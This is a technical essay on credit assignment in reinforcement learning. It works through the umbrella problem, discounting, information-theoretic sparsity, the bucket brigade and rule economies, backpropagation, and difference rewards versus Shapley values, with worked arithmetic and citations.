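# Credit assignment and why learning systems come to model the world

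## Rewards, values and the problem of assigning credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action, or each part of a learner, contributed to an outcome. It arises whenever a result comes after many steps. For example, a chess player who wins in forty moves cannot tell from the win alone which moves were good. The problem is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Knowing how the world works would help, since a learner that can predict where each move leads can also judge what that move was worth. This raises a second question, which is whether a learner that becomes good at acting must develop a model of its surroundings, even if nobody built one in. Researchers have studied this question with both theorems and experiments.

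### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, the learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step, the environment is in some *state* $s$ and the agent takes an *action* $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward* $r$, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks actions from what it has seen. A policy can be random, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is then the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent receives a reward only for the action it took, so if it gets 3 points for turning left, it does not find out how many it would have got for turning right.

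The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A board game in full view of both players comes close to this, but poker does not from a single player's point of view, because the other hands are hidden. *Partial observability* means that what the agent sees does not determine the state of the world. A good policy then has to use the history of observations and actions, or a summary of it such as a belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given that history.

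What the agent is after is the *return*, the total reward from some moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Returns vary from one run to the next, so most methods work with their average. The *value function* is the expected return, either from a state, $v^\pi(s)$, or from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards, $q^\pi(s,a)$. The difference between them is the *advantage*,

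$$A^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Many methods learn an estimate of the value function and use it to judge actions; this estimate is the *critic*.

A *model-based* method learns or starts with a predictor of the environment, and uses it to learn or to choose actions. A *model-free* method trains no component to predict the environment's next state or observation.

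### Three statements of the problem

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gives the classic statement of the credit assignment problem. A game of checkers ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lead to that result, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" The obvious answer is to divide the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. Minsky granted that this works for machines whose parts contribute more or less independently, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

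Minsky cited a system built by R. M. Friedberg as a cautionary example. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and reinforced each instruction whenever the whole program succeeded. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit. He argued that instructions work in groups, so the credit for a working program belongs to the groups. Following Allen Newell, he favoured breaking a problem into subgoals, each with its own success or failure.

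Later writers have not all defined the problem in the same way. In the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski starts with a task, a strategy made of interacting pieces, and some feedback on how well the strategy is doing, and defines credit assignment as the problem of "turning feedback into strategy improvements". The pieces can be rules, employees or the connections of a neural network, so the definition covers a company deciding whom to promote as well as a program learning chess.

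*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience. It sets aside credit among the parts of a network and among several agents. Formally, it defines an *assignment function* $K(c, a, g)$ that takes a context $c$ (such as the current state), an action $a$ and a goal $g$, and returns the action's influence on reaching that goal. The problem is then to use the available data to learn a function that approximates $K$.

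A learner can satisfy one of these definitions and fail the other. One that runs several whole strategies for a while each and keeps whichever scored best has used feedback to improve, but it has no estimate of what any single action contributed. A historian who correctly identifies the decision that lost a battle has such an estimate but has not used it to improve at anything. Demski's definition seems closer to what a learner needs in order to get better. The survey's is easier to test, but only after someone has chosen $K$. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between the choices and do not claim to know the right one. Causal influence would be the most reliable measure, since it still holds when the data change and sometimes when the goal does, but it is very hard to learn from experience alone. Action values are much easier to learn but record little beyond what the current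 task requires.

### The umbrella problem

The "umbrella problem" illustrates the differences with a chain of up to 100 steps in which only the first decision matters. It comes from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a set of small tests, each of one ability of a learning agent. *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Arumugam and Griffiths, presents the problem as a story in which the agent sees a weather forecast, takes an umbrella or leaves it, goes about a long and inconsequential task, and at the end may find itself in the rain.

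In a simplified version of the umbrella problem, there is no forecast and rain is certain. The agent chooses whether to take an umbrella and gets no immediate reward for the choice. It then walks 100 steps, and at each step it gets +1 or −1 by the flip of a fair coin, whatever it does. Then it rains, and the agent gets +1 if it is dry and −1 if it is wet. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a similar setup, with noisy intermediate rewards that do not depend on the first action, and treats the umbrella problem as present to some degree in reinforcement learning tasks generally.

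The coin flips average zero, so without discounting the values are easy to work out. Take an agent that decides about the umbrella at random, half the time each way:

| Action | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the umbrella | +1 | +1 |
| Leaving the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Any action on the walk, with umbrella | +1 | 0 |
| Any action on the walk, without umbrella | −1 | 0 |

An idle step halfway through the walk has the same action value as taking the umbrella. Both have an expected return of +1, because both precede the same dry ending. The advantage subtracts the return the agent could already expect in that state, so it correctly gives the walk no credit.

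An action can therefore be optimal without deserving credit. An optimal policy takes the umbrella and can then do anything, so every later action is optimal even though none of them affects the result. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of the same structure, in which the first of several choices alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. They conclude that solving the control problem, which means finding an optimal policy, is not enough to solve the credit assignment problem. An agent could follow the optimal policy in the umbrella example without representing that the first choice was the one that mattered. If umbrellas later became expensive, it would have no more reason to reconsider that choice than any of the hundred that followed.

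However, an action's advantage depends on the policy. Once the agent always takes the umbrella, taking it is the average action, so its advantage drops to 0, and leaving it has an advantage of −2. The choice matters as much as before, but this now shows only in the advantage of leaving the umbrella, which the agent no longer tries.

Discounting also distorts credit. *Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason in steps, takes the idea of an assignment function from the survey and uses the discounted action value as that function. This measure gives an action less influence the further it is from the outcome, but in the umbrella example the most distant action has all the influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward, 101 steps after the choice, counts for about 0.36 of its full size when the agent evaluates the umbrella. The two options keep their ranking,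 but the gap between them falls from 2 points to about 0.7. The variation due to luck on the walk, which has a standard deviation of 10 points without discounting, shrinks much less, so the agent needs more episodes to detect the gap.

Arumugam and Griffiths think the field still lacks a precise formal account of credit. Learning algorithms are usually judged by *regret*, how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible performance. Regret doesn't measure credit assignment, because an agent that always takes the umbrella has zero regret whether or not it has learned why the umbrella matters. Arumugam and Griffiths propose measuring how much information the state and action at each step carry about the return, and comparing that profile with the optimal policy's. This is a reasonable first attempt, but it has a problem in the umbrella example. The first action never varies under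 the optimal policy, so it carries no information about the return. All of that information is in the walk, where the coins fall. The ideal profile would therefore give the decisive action no credit. Any measure that considers only what varies under the agent's own policy will have this problem, and avoiding it requires considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Three things people mean by a model of the world

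Questions about what would have happened otherwise lead back to models, and here the vocabulary gets slippery. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and adopts a broad definition: a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That is a sensible umbrella term for a survey. For the question of what a learner must contain it is too broad, because it runs together three claims that need different evidence:

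- The learner represents hidden facts about its surroundings.
- What it has learned fixes how the world responds to its actions.
- It runs that knowledge forward, step by step, without acting.

The term *world model* is most useful if it applies only to something in an agent from which one can predict how the agent's actions will affect later states or observations. Running a world model forward is called *simulation*.

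A system can represent a hidden fact without having a world model. Osband and colleagues include a test in which the agent sees one of two signals, waits through a number of steps in which its actions change nothing, and then must choose the action that matches the signal. To succeed, it has to remember one bit of information about something it can no longer see. A program that stored the signal and repeated it at the end would pass without containing any prediction about what actions do to the world. In their experiments, an agent with a recurrent network, which has a working memory, did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. The cutoff matched its training procedure, which passed error signals back over 30 steps. Agents without memory failed at every length above one.

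Memory, the ability this test isolates, is also separate from credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's credit assignment length as, roughly, the number of steps of reward one must add up before the best action looks better than the others. In the umbrella problem, that length is the whole episode, but the agent needs no memory beyond its current observation. In the signal test, the length is a single step, but the agent's memory has to span the episode. In the paper's experiments, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, let agents remember observations from 1,500 steps back but did not improve their long-range credit assignment.

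A system can also have a world model without ever simulating. For example, an agent in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, might have a table that lists how many steps it takes to get from each square to each destination, for each possible first move. To get from square 3 to square 5, the agent compares two entries, 2 steps if it starts by going right and 4 if it starts by going left, and chooses the move with the smaller number. It never works out an intermediate position. Yet a reader could work out from the table exactly where every move leads, because that square is always the one destination listed as a single step away.

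If the agent loses one point per step until it arrives, these entries are undiscounted action values with the sign reversed. A learner could therefore fill in the whole table from rewards, one destination at a time, without ever training a component to predict the next square. Its method would be model-free by the standard definition, but it would still end up with a world model. "Model-free" describes only how a method trains, so it doesn't rule out a model in the trained agent. Demski makes a related point about critics: methods that use them count as model-free because nothing in them learns to predict observations, but the critic still learns to predict the expected return.

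To simulate, the corridor agent would have to work out that moving right from square 3 leads to square 4, and that moving right again leads to square 5, then choose its first move based on that imagined trip. Its behaviour in the corridor might be identical whether or not it simulates. Reading the table is enough to show that the agent has a world model, but showing that it simulates would require detecting that it computes the intermediate squares and that its choice depends on them.

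## Why delay and chance hide the effect of an action

A learner with no model of its environment has only its own record of actions and rewards, and several things can keep that record from showing what an action did. Pignatelli and colleagues sort these difficulties by three properties of a task. *Depth* is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. *Density* is how much actions influence outcomes; it falls when chance plays a large part or when very few actions lead to the goal. *Breadth* is the number of different histories that end in the same outcome. The umbrella problem combines great depth with low density, and its arithmetic is simple enough to show how much harder each makes credit assignment.

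### Delay

Sometimes the agent only has to wait for a late outcome, as in the umbrella problem. In other cases, the outcome also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. In a *key-to-door* task, the agent has to pick up a key early on and use it to open a door much later. Picking up the key is useful only if the agent later opens the door, so the agent has little reason to take the key until it has learned about the door, which it can't do without the key.

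More steps also mean more possible causes of the outcome. Suppose the umbrella problem has no coin flips, and the learner knows that one of the 101 steps decides the result, but not which one. If the learner acts at random, each irrelevant action matches the outcome only about half the time, so each new episode rules out about half of the remaining candidates. About ten episodes are enough, and a walk ten times as long would take only three or four more. So delay by itself need not require much data. It does when chance also affects the outcome, or when the learning method handles delay badly.

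### Rewards unrelated to the action

With the coin flips back in place, the agent's return is +1 or −1 for the umbrella choice plus the sum of $N$ flips. That sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so on a 100-step walk the difference between the choices is 2 points, while the noise is about 10 points per episode. An agent that tried each choice once and compared the returns would rank them wrongly about two times in five.

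Averaging over more episodes helps, but slowly. If the agent makes each choice $n$ times, the difference between its two average returns has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n} + \frac{N}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2N}{n}}.$$

A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors. Setting $2 = 2\sqrt{2N/n}$ gives $n = 2N$, which is 200 episodes of each choice for a walk of 100 steps and 20,000 of each for a walk of 10,000. Each episode also lasts $N$ steps, so the total experience needed grows with the square of $N$, from about 40,000 steps to 400 million.

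A learner that knows the flips do not depend on the umbrella can ignore them and look only at the final reward. It needs one episode of each choice, however long the walk is, rather than 200. A world model could supply this information about which later events the action affects.

Without such knowledge, the simplest approach is to credit an action with every reward that comes after it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is right on average but typically has high variance, so the agent needs a lot of experience. They expect the problem to get worse as environments grow, because each action then affects a smaller part of the outcome. Much of the design of learning algorithms aims to reduce this variance.

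### Discounting and the preference for recent actions

One way to reduce the noise is to count later rewards for less. Whether this helps depends on when the action takes effect. Consider a reversed umbrella problem, in which the agent gets its +1 or −1 immediately after the choice and then walks 100 steps of coin flips. Without discounting it is exactly as hard as the original, since the gap and the noise are the same. With discounting the two come apart. The same calculation gives the approximate number of episodes of each choice that the agent needs:

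| Discount factor | Reward right after the choice | Reward after the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 200 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 85 | 650 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 15 billion |

A discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the noise from 10 points to about 2 in both problems. The gap stays at 2 points in the reversed problem, so the agent detects it quickly, but it shrinks to about 0.00005 points in the original.

Discounting can also change which action is best. In the *discounting chain*, another of the small tests by Osband and colleagues, the first action leads to a final reward of 1 or slightly more, after a delay that varies. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1.1 is worth slightly less than a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps earlier. An agent that maximises the discounted return will then choose the smaller reward, however much data it has.

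Many learning methods also give most of the credit for a good or bad outcome to whatever the agent did just before it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as using closeness in time as a stand-in for causation, and Arumugam and Griffiths compare it to the fallacy *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* ("after it, therefore because of it"). In the umbrella problem, such a method gives the most credit to the last idle steps before the rain.

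The rule is still a reasonable default, since many actions do have their main effects quickly. It has also been tested mostly on easy problems. Ni and colleagues observe that popular benchmarks, such as Atari games and MuJoCo's simulated robots, give mostly immediate rewards and so mainly require assigning credit over short periods. Good scores on them are weak evidence that a method could handle the umbrella problem.

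### Actions that change nothing

Some idle actions will look useful by luck. Suppose the agent acts at random for 400 episodes, enough to detect the effect of the umbrella on a walk of 100 steps. If it then applies the same two-standard-error test to every step, about five of the hundred idle steps will also pass. Finding out which step mattered therefore requires a stricter test and more data than comparing the two umbrella choices when the agent already suspects that the umbrella matters.

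*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small task to test whether credit assignment methods give credit to an action that has no effect. The agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, one choice of last action always earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the "luck" branch, a fair coin flip sets the reward to 0 or 1, whatever the agent does. The last action on the luck branch should therefore get no credit, but of the methods the paper compared, only the advantage and its own new method gave it none.

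The advantage has a problem with the first action instead. While the agent acts at random, both branches give an average return of 0.5, so the choice between them has an advantage of zero. Once the agent has learned the right last action, the skill branch is worth 1 and the luck branch still 0.5, so the first action matters. Li and colleagues think a good method should give more credit to choosing the skill branch from the start. But if the agent will act at random afterwards, the choice of branch makes no difference to the expected return. The advantage is correct for the current policy but doesn't show what the branch could be worth under a better one, much as with the key and the door.

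### Different routes to the same state

In most environments, different sequences of actions can lead to the same state, which chess players call a transposition. For example, there are 70 shortest routes to a goal four squares to the right and four squares up on an open grid, and no single step is essential. Pignatelli and colleagues call the result a *dilution* of credit.

Dilution rarely stops an agent from performing well, since a task with many solutions is easier to solve. But common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so their estimates for the others stay poor. Pignatelli and colleagues argue that this makes the advantage inaccurate, because the advantage compares each action with an average over the alternatives. That average weights actions by how often the policy takes them, so a bad estimate for a rarely taken action does little harm at first. It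 does more harm if the environment changes and the agent's usual route closes, because the agent then has to choose among routes it never properly evaluated.

### The missing alternative

All of these difficulties would shrink if the agent could see what returns its other options would have produced. Suppose it takes the umbrella, walks 100 steps and gets a return of 7. With the same coin flips and no umbrella, it would have got 5. The flips contribute equally to both returns, so a learner that saw both would find after one walk that the umbrella added exactly 2.

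The agent sees only the 7. To find out about the other choice, it has to start a new episode with new coin flips, and the totals of two separate walks of 100 steps typically differ by about 14 points. Averaging out that difference is why it needs the 200 episodes of each choice. As Mesnard and colleagues put it, model-free methods can learn from an episode only about the actions the agent took in it. An action value covers the untaken action, but only as an average over every walk that might follow, so the agent can't use it to work out what would have happened with this episode's coin flips.

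### Rare rewards and missing information

Researchers often blame difficult credit assignment on *sparse* rewards, meaning that the reward is zero almost everywhere. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, show with a simple argument that this can't be the real cause. Take any task with sparse rewards and add the same positive constant to every reward. The agent now gets a reward at every step, but the best policy is the same and finding it is no easier. (The argument needs episodes of fixed length, or ones that never end. If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, a bonus for every step rewards it for dawdling.)

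What the agent lacks, on their account, is information about how its actions relate to its returns. They measure this with

$$I(A; Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big) \right].$$

Here $Z$ is the return, $p(Z \mid s)$ is the distribution of returns from state $s$ under the current policy, and $p(Z \mid s,a)$ is that distribution once the action $a$ is known. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution departs from the first, and is zero if they are the same. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits. A task is *$\varepsilon$-information-sparse* if this average is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the learner might start with.

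In the umbrella problem, if the agent acts at random and there are no coin flips, the umbrella choice carries one bit of information about the return. With 100 flips it carries about 0.007 bits, and with 10,000 about 0.00007. Yet by a count of rewards, the version with coin flips is denser, because it has a reward at every step. Measuring information also explains why some added rewards help and others do not. A constant bonus gives the agent no information about its actions, whereas a penalty for distance from the goal makes almost every move affect the return.

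The measure ignores delay, however. In a version of the walk without coin flips, moving the decisive choice from the beginning to the end would not change the score. The score also depends on which policies are considered. Arumugam and colleagues consider only the policies a learner might start with, while Pignatelli and colleagues, who adopt the idea in their survey, take the maximum over all policies. On a lock that opens only for the right sequence of ten binary choices, a random policy gets about 0.001 bits per decision, because it almost never opens the lock. A policy that always gets the first nine choices right and picks the last at random gets 0.1 bits per decision, about a hundred times as much. The survey's definition therefore makes the lock look much easier than it is for a beginner, and the original definition seems the better guide to how hard learning will be.

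So far, this approach describes the problem but does not solve it. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how to build such measures into learning algorithms, and Pignatelli and colleagues found no experiments showing that the underlying comparison of return distributions works as a measure of credit in practice.

### Tests that separate delay from noise

Because delay and noise affect learning so differently, a good diagnostic test should vary them separately. Osband and colleagues do this only in part. One of their tests varies the length of the umbrella problem and gives the agent 1,000 episodes, and another varies the number of features in the problem. To test noise, they repeat five basic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and add random disturbances to the reward at five strengths, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. But these tasks differ from the umbrella problem, and lengthening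 the umbrella problem also adds confounding events. If an agent fails on the long version, we can't tell from the score whether delay or chance was responsible.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) uses cleaner variations on the umbrella problem. The first action again decides a final reward of +1 or −1. Chains have either 5 to 30 steps or 5 to 50, and each range comes with and without random rewards of +1 or −1 along the way. Another version hides the two relevant bits of each observation among 20 random ones. The chains were used to train a system that invents its own learning rules, but they would work equally well as a test. If a learner fails on long chains without noise, the problem is how it handles time, because one episode of each choice contains all the data it needs to rank them. A learner that fails only on the noisy chains may just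 need more episodes.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe two other tests that each isolate one difficulty. The *aliasing chain* has delay but no noise. Its outcome depends only on the first action, and the states in between look identical and give no reward. In the *ambiguous bandit*, the payout is noisy but comes almost immediately. Each of the two actions usually gives its own random payout, one slightly higher on average, but sometimes gives the other action's payout instead.

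Ni and colleagues tested delay in a maze whose corridor ends in a junction, with the goal on one side or the other. A signal at one square shows which side is correct. In the *passive* version, the memory test that transformers passed at 1,500 steps, the agent starts on that square. In the *active* version, the signal is one step behind the starting square, so the agent must first step away from the junction, and that step is rewarded only at the end. Both transformers and an older kind of recurrent network failed once this delay reached 250 steps. The transformers had already remembered the signal for far longer, and the agents did reach the junction, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. But as in the key-to-door task, the first step helps only an agent that later uses what it gained, so delay may not be the only cause of the failure.

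Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of credit assignment length ignores the variance of intermediate rewards. The measure gives the umbrella problem the same length with and without coin flips, although on a 100-step walk, ranking the choices takes 200 times as much data when the coin flips are included.

An agent's total reward may not show whether it has learned the effect of an action. In one version of the key-to-door task, the agent collects apples for small rewards between finding the key and reaching the door. A high total can then mean that the agent has learned what the key is for, or just that it is good at picking apples. Pignatelli and colleagues think the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task is more informative. They also recommend comparing the credit a method assigns with the true causes, when the task's designers know them.

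Even so, a low completion rate can mean that the agent never found the door, which is a failure of exploration. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest measuring how small the share of successful episodes in an agent's experience can be before the agent stops learning from them. A method that needs fewer successes is better at assigning credit, regardless of how well it finds them. When they wrote their survey, nobody had yet used this test.

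## Dividing credit among parts that act together

Delay makes it hard to tell which action mattered, but even a single action has many causes inside the system that produced it. *Structural credit assignment* is the problem of dividing credit among parts that act together, such as the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another), the rules of a program or the members of a team. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) contrasts it with temporal credit assignment, the problem of finding the step at which something went wrong. Minsky's complaint about Friedberg's random programs was about structural credit assignment.

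### Rules that pay each other

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes an early solution in which if-then rules activate one another by posting messages. Each rule has a *strength*. When several rules match the current messages, each bids a fraction of its strength, and only the highest bidders act. A winning rule transfers the strength it bid to the rules whose messages activated it, and later receives bids from the rules that its own message activates. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

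Suppose rules A, B and C fire in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, and C earns a reward of 50. In the first run, A and B receive as much as they pay, while C pays 10 and receives 50, which takes it to 140. In the second run, C bids 14, so B rises to 104. A gains nothing until the third run, when B bids 10.4. Credit moves back one rule per run, so a rule $n$ steps before the reward gains nothing for about $n$ runs. But the system needs no record of long sequences, because every payment is between neighbours. As a shortcut, Holland suggested a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as "going home", which can pass credit from the end of the plan to its beginning on the next run.

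If the runs continue, all three rules settle at a strength of 500. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proved for a simplified version that the rules in a chain always settle at equal strengths. An idle step in the chain therefore ends up with as much strength as the decisive one, which is the same limitation that action values have in the umbrella problem.

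A worse problem was that rules could collect payment without contributing. Holland considered a "parasite" that posts the message a useful rule is waiting for, but doesn't do the work in the environment that the useful rule also needs. He argued that the parasite would go broke, because it would pay its own bid and the useful rule would often fail to fire. But he left aside the case in which the parasite is active at the same time as the rule that does the work. The useful rule then fires, and under his simplest payment scheme the parasite gets half of the useful rule's bid.

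Rules could exploit the environment's reward in the same way. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, pointed out that any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse. They called this a tragedy of the commons. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, this difficulty split the field, and one camp stopped crediting individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set as a unit.

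The bucket brigade can misassign credit even without parasites. Grefenstette built an example in which one rule fires in two situations and earns 1,000 in one of them and nothing in the other. Its bids reflect what it usually earns, so a rule that leads to the worthless situation still collects high payments. After 1,000 episodes, that rule had a strength of 644, against 300 for a rival that led to a reward of 300. The system averaged a reward of 526 out of a possible 650. A cruder scheme, which credited every rule that had fired with the final reward at the end of each episode, averaged 628.

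Baum and Durdanovic's remedy was to let only one program at a time own the whole world. That program pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward, and sells the world to the next bidder. These trades neither create nor destroy money, so if the other programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total reward. The system learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic deliberately let programs create money, the system learned to exploit that instead of solving the hard problems.

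The idea has recently come back with language models in place of rules. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for the right to act and pay their bids to the previous agent. Rich agents produced variants of themselves, and amended versions replaced bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs went from 15.9% correct to an average of 43.9% across runs, and to 57.0% in the best run. The same model working alone without the limit got 51.9%. It's unclear how much the auctions contributed. On a financial research task, removing them lowered the average score from 52.5% to 48.0%, while no longer replacing bankrupt agents lowered it to 26.0%.

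Prices also pass credit back to earlier agents only if buyers compete. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with no rival bids as little as it can, so the agents before it earn too little to cover their costs. Competition between exact copies of each agent would push the price up to the full value of the work, leaving the winner with no profit and so no reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues got workable markets by using agents that were similar but not identical.

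### Two ways to credit the weights of a network

A neural network may have billions of weights, and training usually starts from a single number, the *loss*, which measures how badly the network did. The *gradient* $g$ lists, for each of the $D$ weights, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

We can estimate the gradient without knowing how the network works. We nudge all the weights at once by small random amounts, measure how much the loss changes, and credit each weight with that change multiplied by its own nudge. Suppose a network has two weights and a true gradient of (3, 1), and we nudge each weight up or down at random by one small unit. If both go up, the loss rises by 4 units and the estimate is (4, 4). If the first goes up and the second goes down, the loss rises by 2 and the estimate is (2,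 −2). The other two combinations give the same two estimates, so although each estimate is wrong, their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

In general, if $\psi_i$ is the nudge to weight $i$, drawn with mean 0 and variance 1 and then scaled down to be small, the estimate for that weight is approximately

$$\hat g_i \approx g_i\psi_i^2 + \psi_i\sum_{j\neq i} g_j\psi_j .$$

The first term averages to the true value $g_i$. The second averages to zero, but in any one trial it adds the effects of all the other weights, which act here like the coin flips on the umbrella walk. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, give the expected squared error. For nudges from a normal distribution it is

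$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2 = (D+1)\,\|g\|^2,$$

and averaging over $n$ trials divides it by $n$.

That error is very large, since an estimate consisting entirely of zeros would have a squared error of only $\|g\|^2$. A network with a million weights needs about a million trials to match that. With the same number of trials, one could nudge the weights one at a time and measure the gradient almost exactly. Random nudges can still train a network, because the errors in many small steps partly cancel, but progress gets slower as the network grows. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) shows that restricting the nudges to a simpler, more regular form reduces the computation per trial but leaves the number of trials proportional to $D$.

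*Backpropagation*, the standard method for training neural networks, gets the exact gradient by working backwards from the loss. If unit $i$ feeds into several later units $j$, its effect on the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's activity. The effects of the later units are already known by the time the calculation reaches unit $i$, and the second factor follows from the weights and the activities in the forward pass. One backward sweep therefore covers every weight. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the cost at less than six times that of computing the loss, and typically two to three times, however many weights there are. The main drawback is memory, since the method has to store or recompute the intermediate results of the forward pass.

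Demski calls backpropagation the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Both pass credit back along chains, but the bucket brigade bases it on the credit a rule usually receives, while backpropagation bases it on how each unit affects the loss for the particular input. An active unit that has no effect on the loss gets a gradient of zero, so parasites receive no credit.

Backpropagation takes so much less computation because it uses the exact formulas for how each part of the network affects the next. Using only some of these formulas gives part of the saving. Hübotter and colleagues describe a method that nudges the units' activities and uses the known formula only for the last step, from a unit's activity to its incoming weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 output activities, so for a single example the error is about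 1,000 times smaller than when nudging the weights. The advantage is smaller when the reward covers a whole batch of examples or when many layers are nudged together.

Backpropagation fails in networks whose units switch on or off at random, because their outputs don't change smoothly, but the network's structure still helps assign credit. Young (2024), in *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, treats each unit as a small reinforcement learning agent and uses the known connections to work out its credit. The estimates are correct on average and provably less noisy than those of REINFORCE, a standard method that credits each random choice with the overall reward. They take about as much computation as a forward pass.

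An agent in an environment has the formulas for only part of the chain from its weights to the outcome. It can trace how its weights produced the decision to take an umbrella, but it doesn't have the formula that connects taking the umbrella to being dry. It has to learn that connection from experience, either as a value or as a model of the environment, through which it can then backpropagate too.

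### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A gradient shows how to change a part, not how much the part contributed. Once a network has reached its lowest possible loss, every weight has a gradient of zero, even weights the network would fail without. To judge how much members of a team contributed, it often makes more sense to ask what would happen without them.

The *difference reward* does this directly. If $G(N)$ is the outcome for the whole team $N$, member $i$ gets

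$$d_i = G(N) - G(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The *Shapley value*, which comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games, imagines the members joining one at a time. It records how much the outcome improves when member $i$ joins, and averages this over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[G(S\cup\{i\})-G(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the group that joined before $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes first.

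Suppose two people can win a prize of 10. In one version both must take part, and in the other either could win it alone.

| | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

If two people are both needed to produce a value of 10, whoever joins second adds 10 and whoever joins first adds nothing. If either person is enough, whoever joins first adds 10 and whoever joins second adds nothing. Each person joins first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5 in both cases.

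Shapley values always add up to the total (provided an empty team earns nothing), which makes them suitable for dividing a prize. Difference rewards don't always add up to the total, and here they sum to 20 or to 0. But they show what the team would lose if one person left, which the Shapley value of 5 does not. They also take less computation. A team of 20 needs 20 extra evaluations for difference rewards, while exact Shapley values require the outcome for each of about a million possible groups.

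Difference rewards also have an advantage for learning because the subtracted term does not depend on the member's action. Any change of action that raises a member's difference reward therefore raises the team's outcome by the same amount. Suppose either person is enough to win the prize of 10, and each could instead earn 3 for the team elsewhere. The team does best if one of them leaves, for a total of 13. If the other person stays, difference rewards give a person 0 for staying and 3 for leaving. Shapley values give 5 for staying and 3 for leaving, so both would stay and the team would earn only 10. Difference rewards can also fail, because if both people respond at once and leave, the team earns 6.

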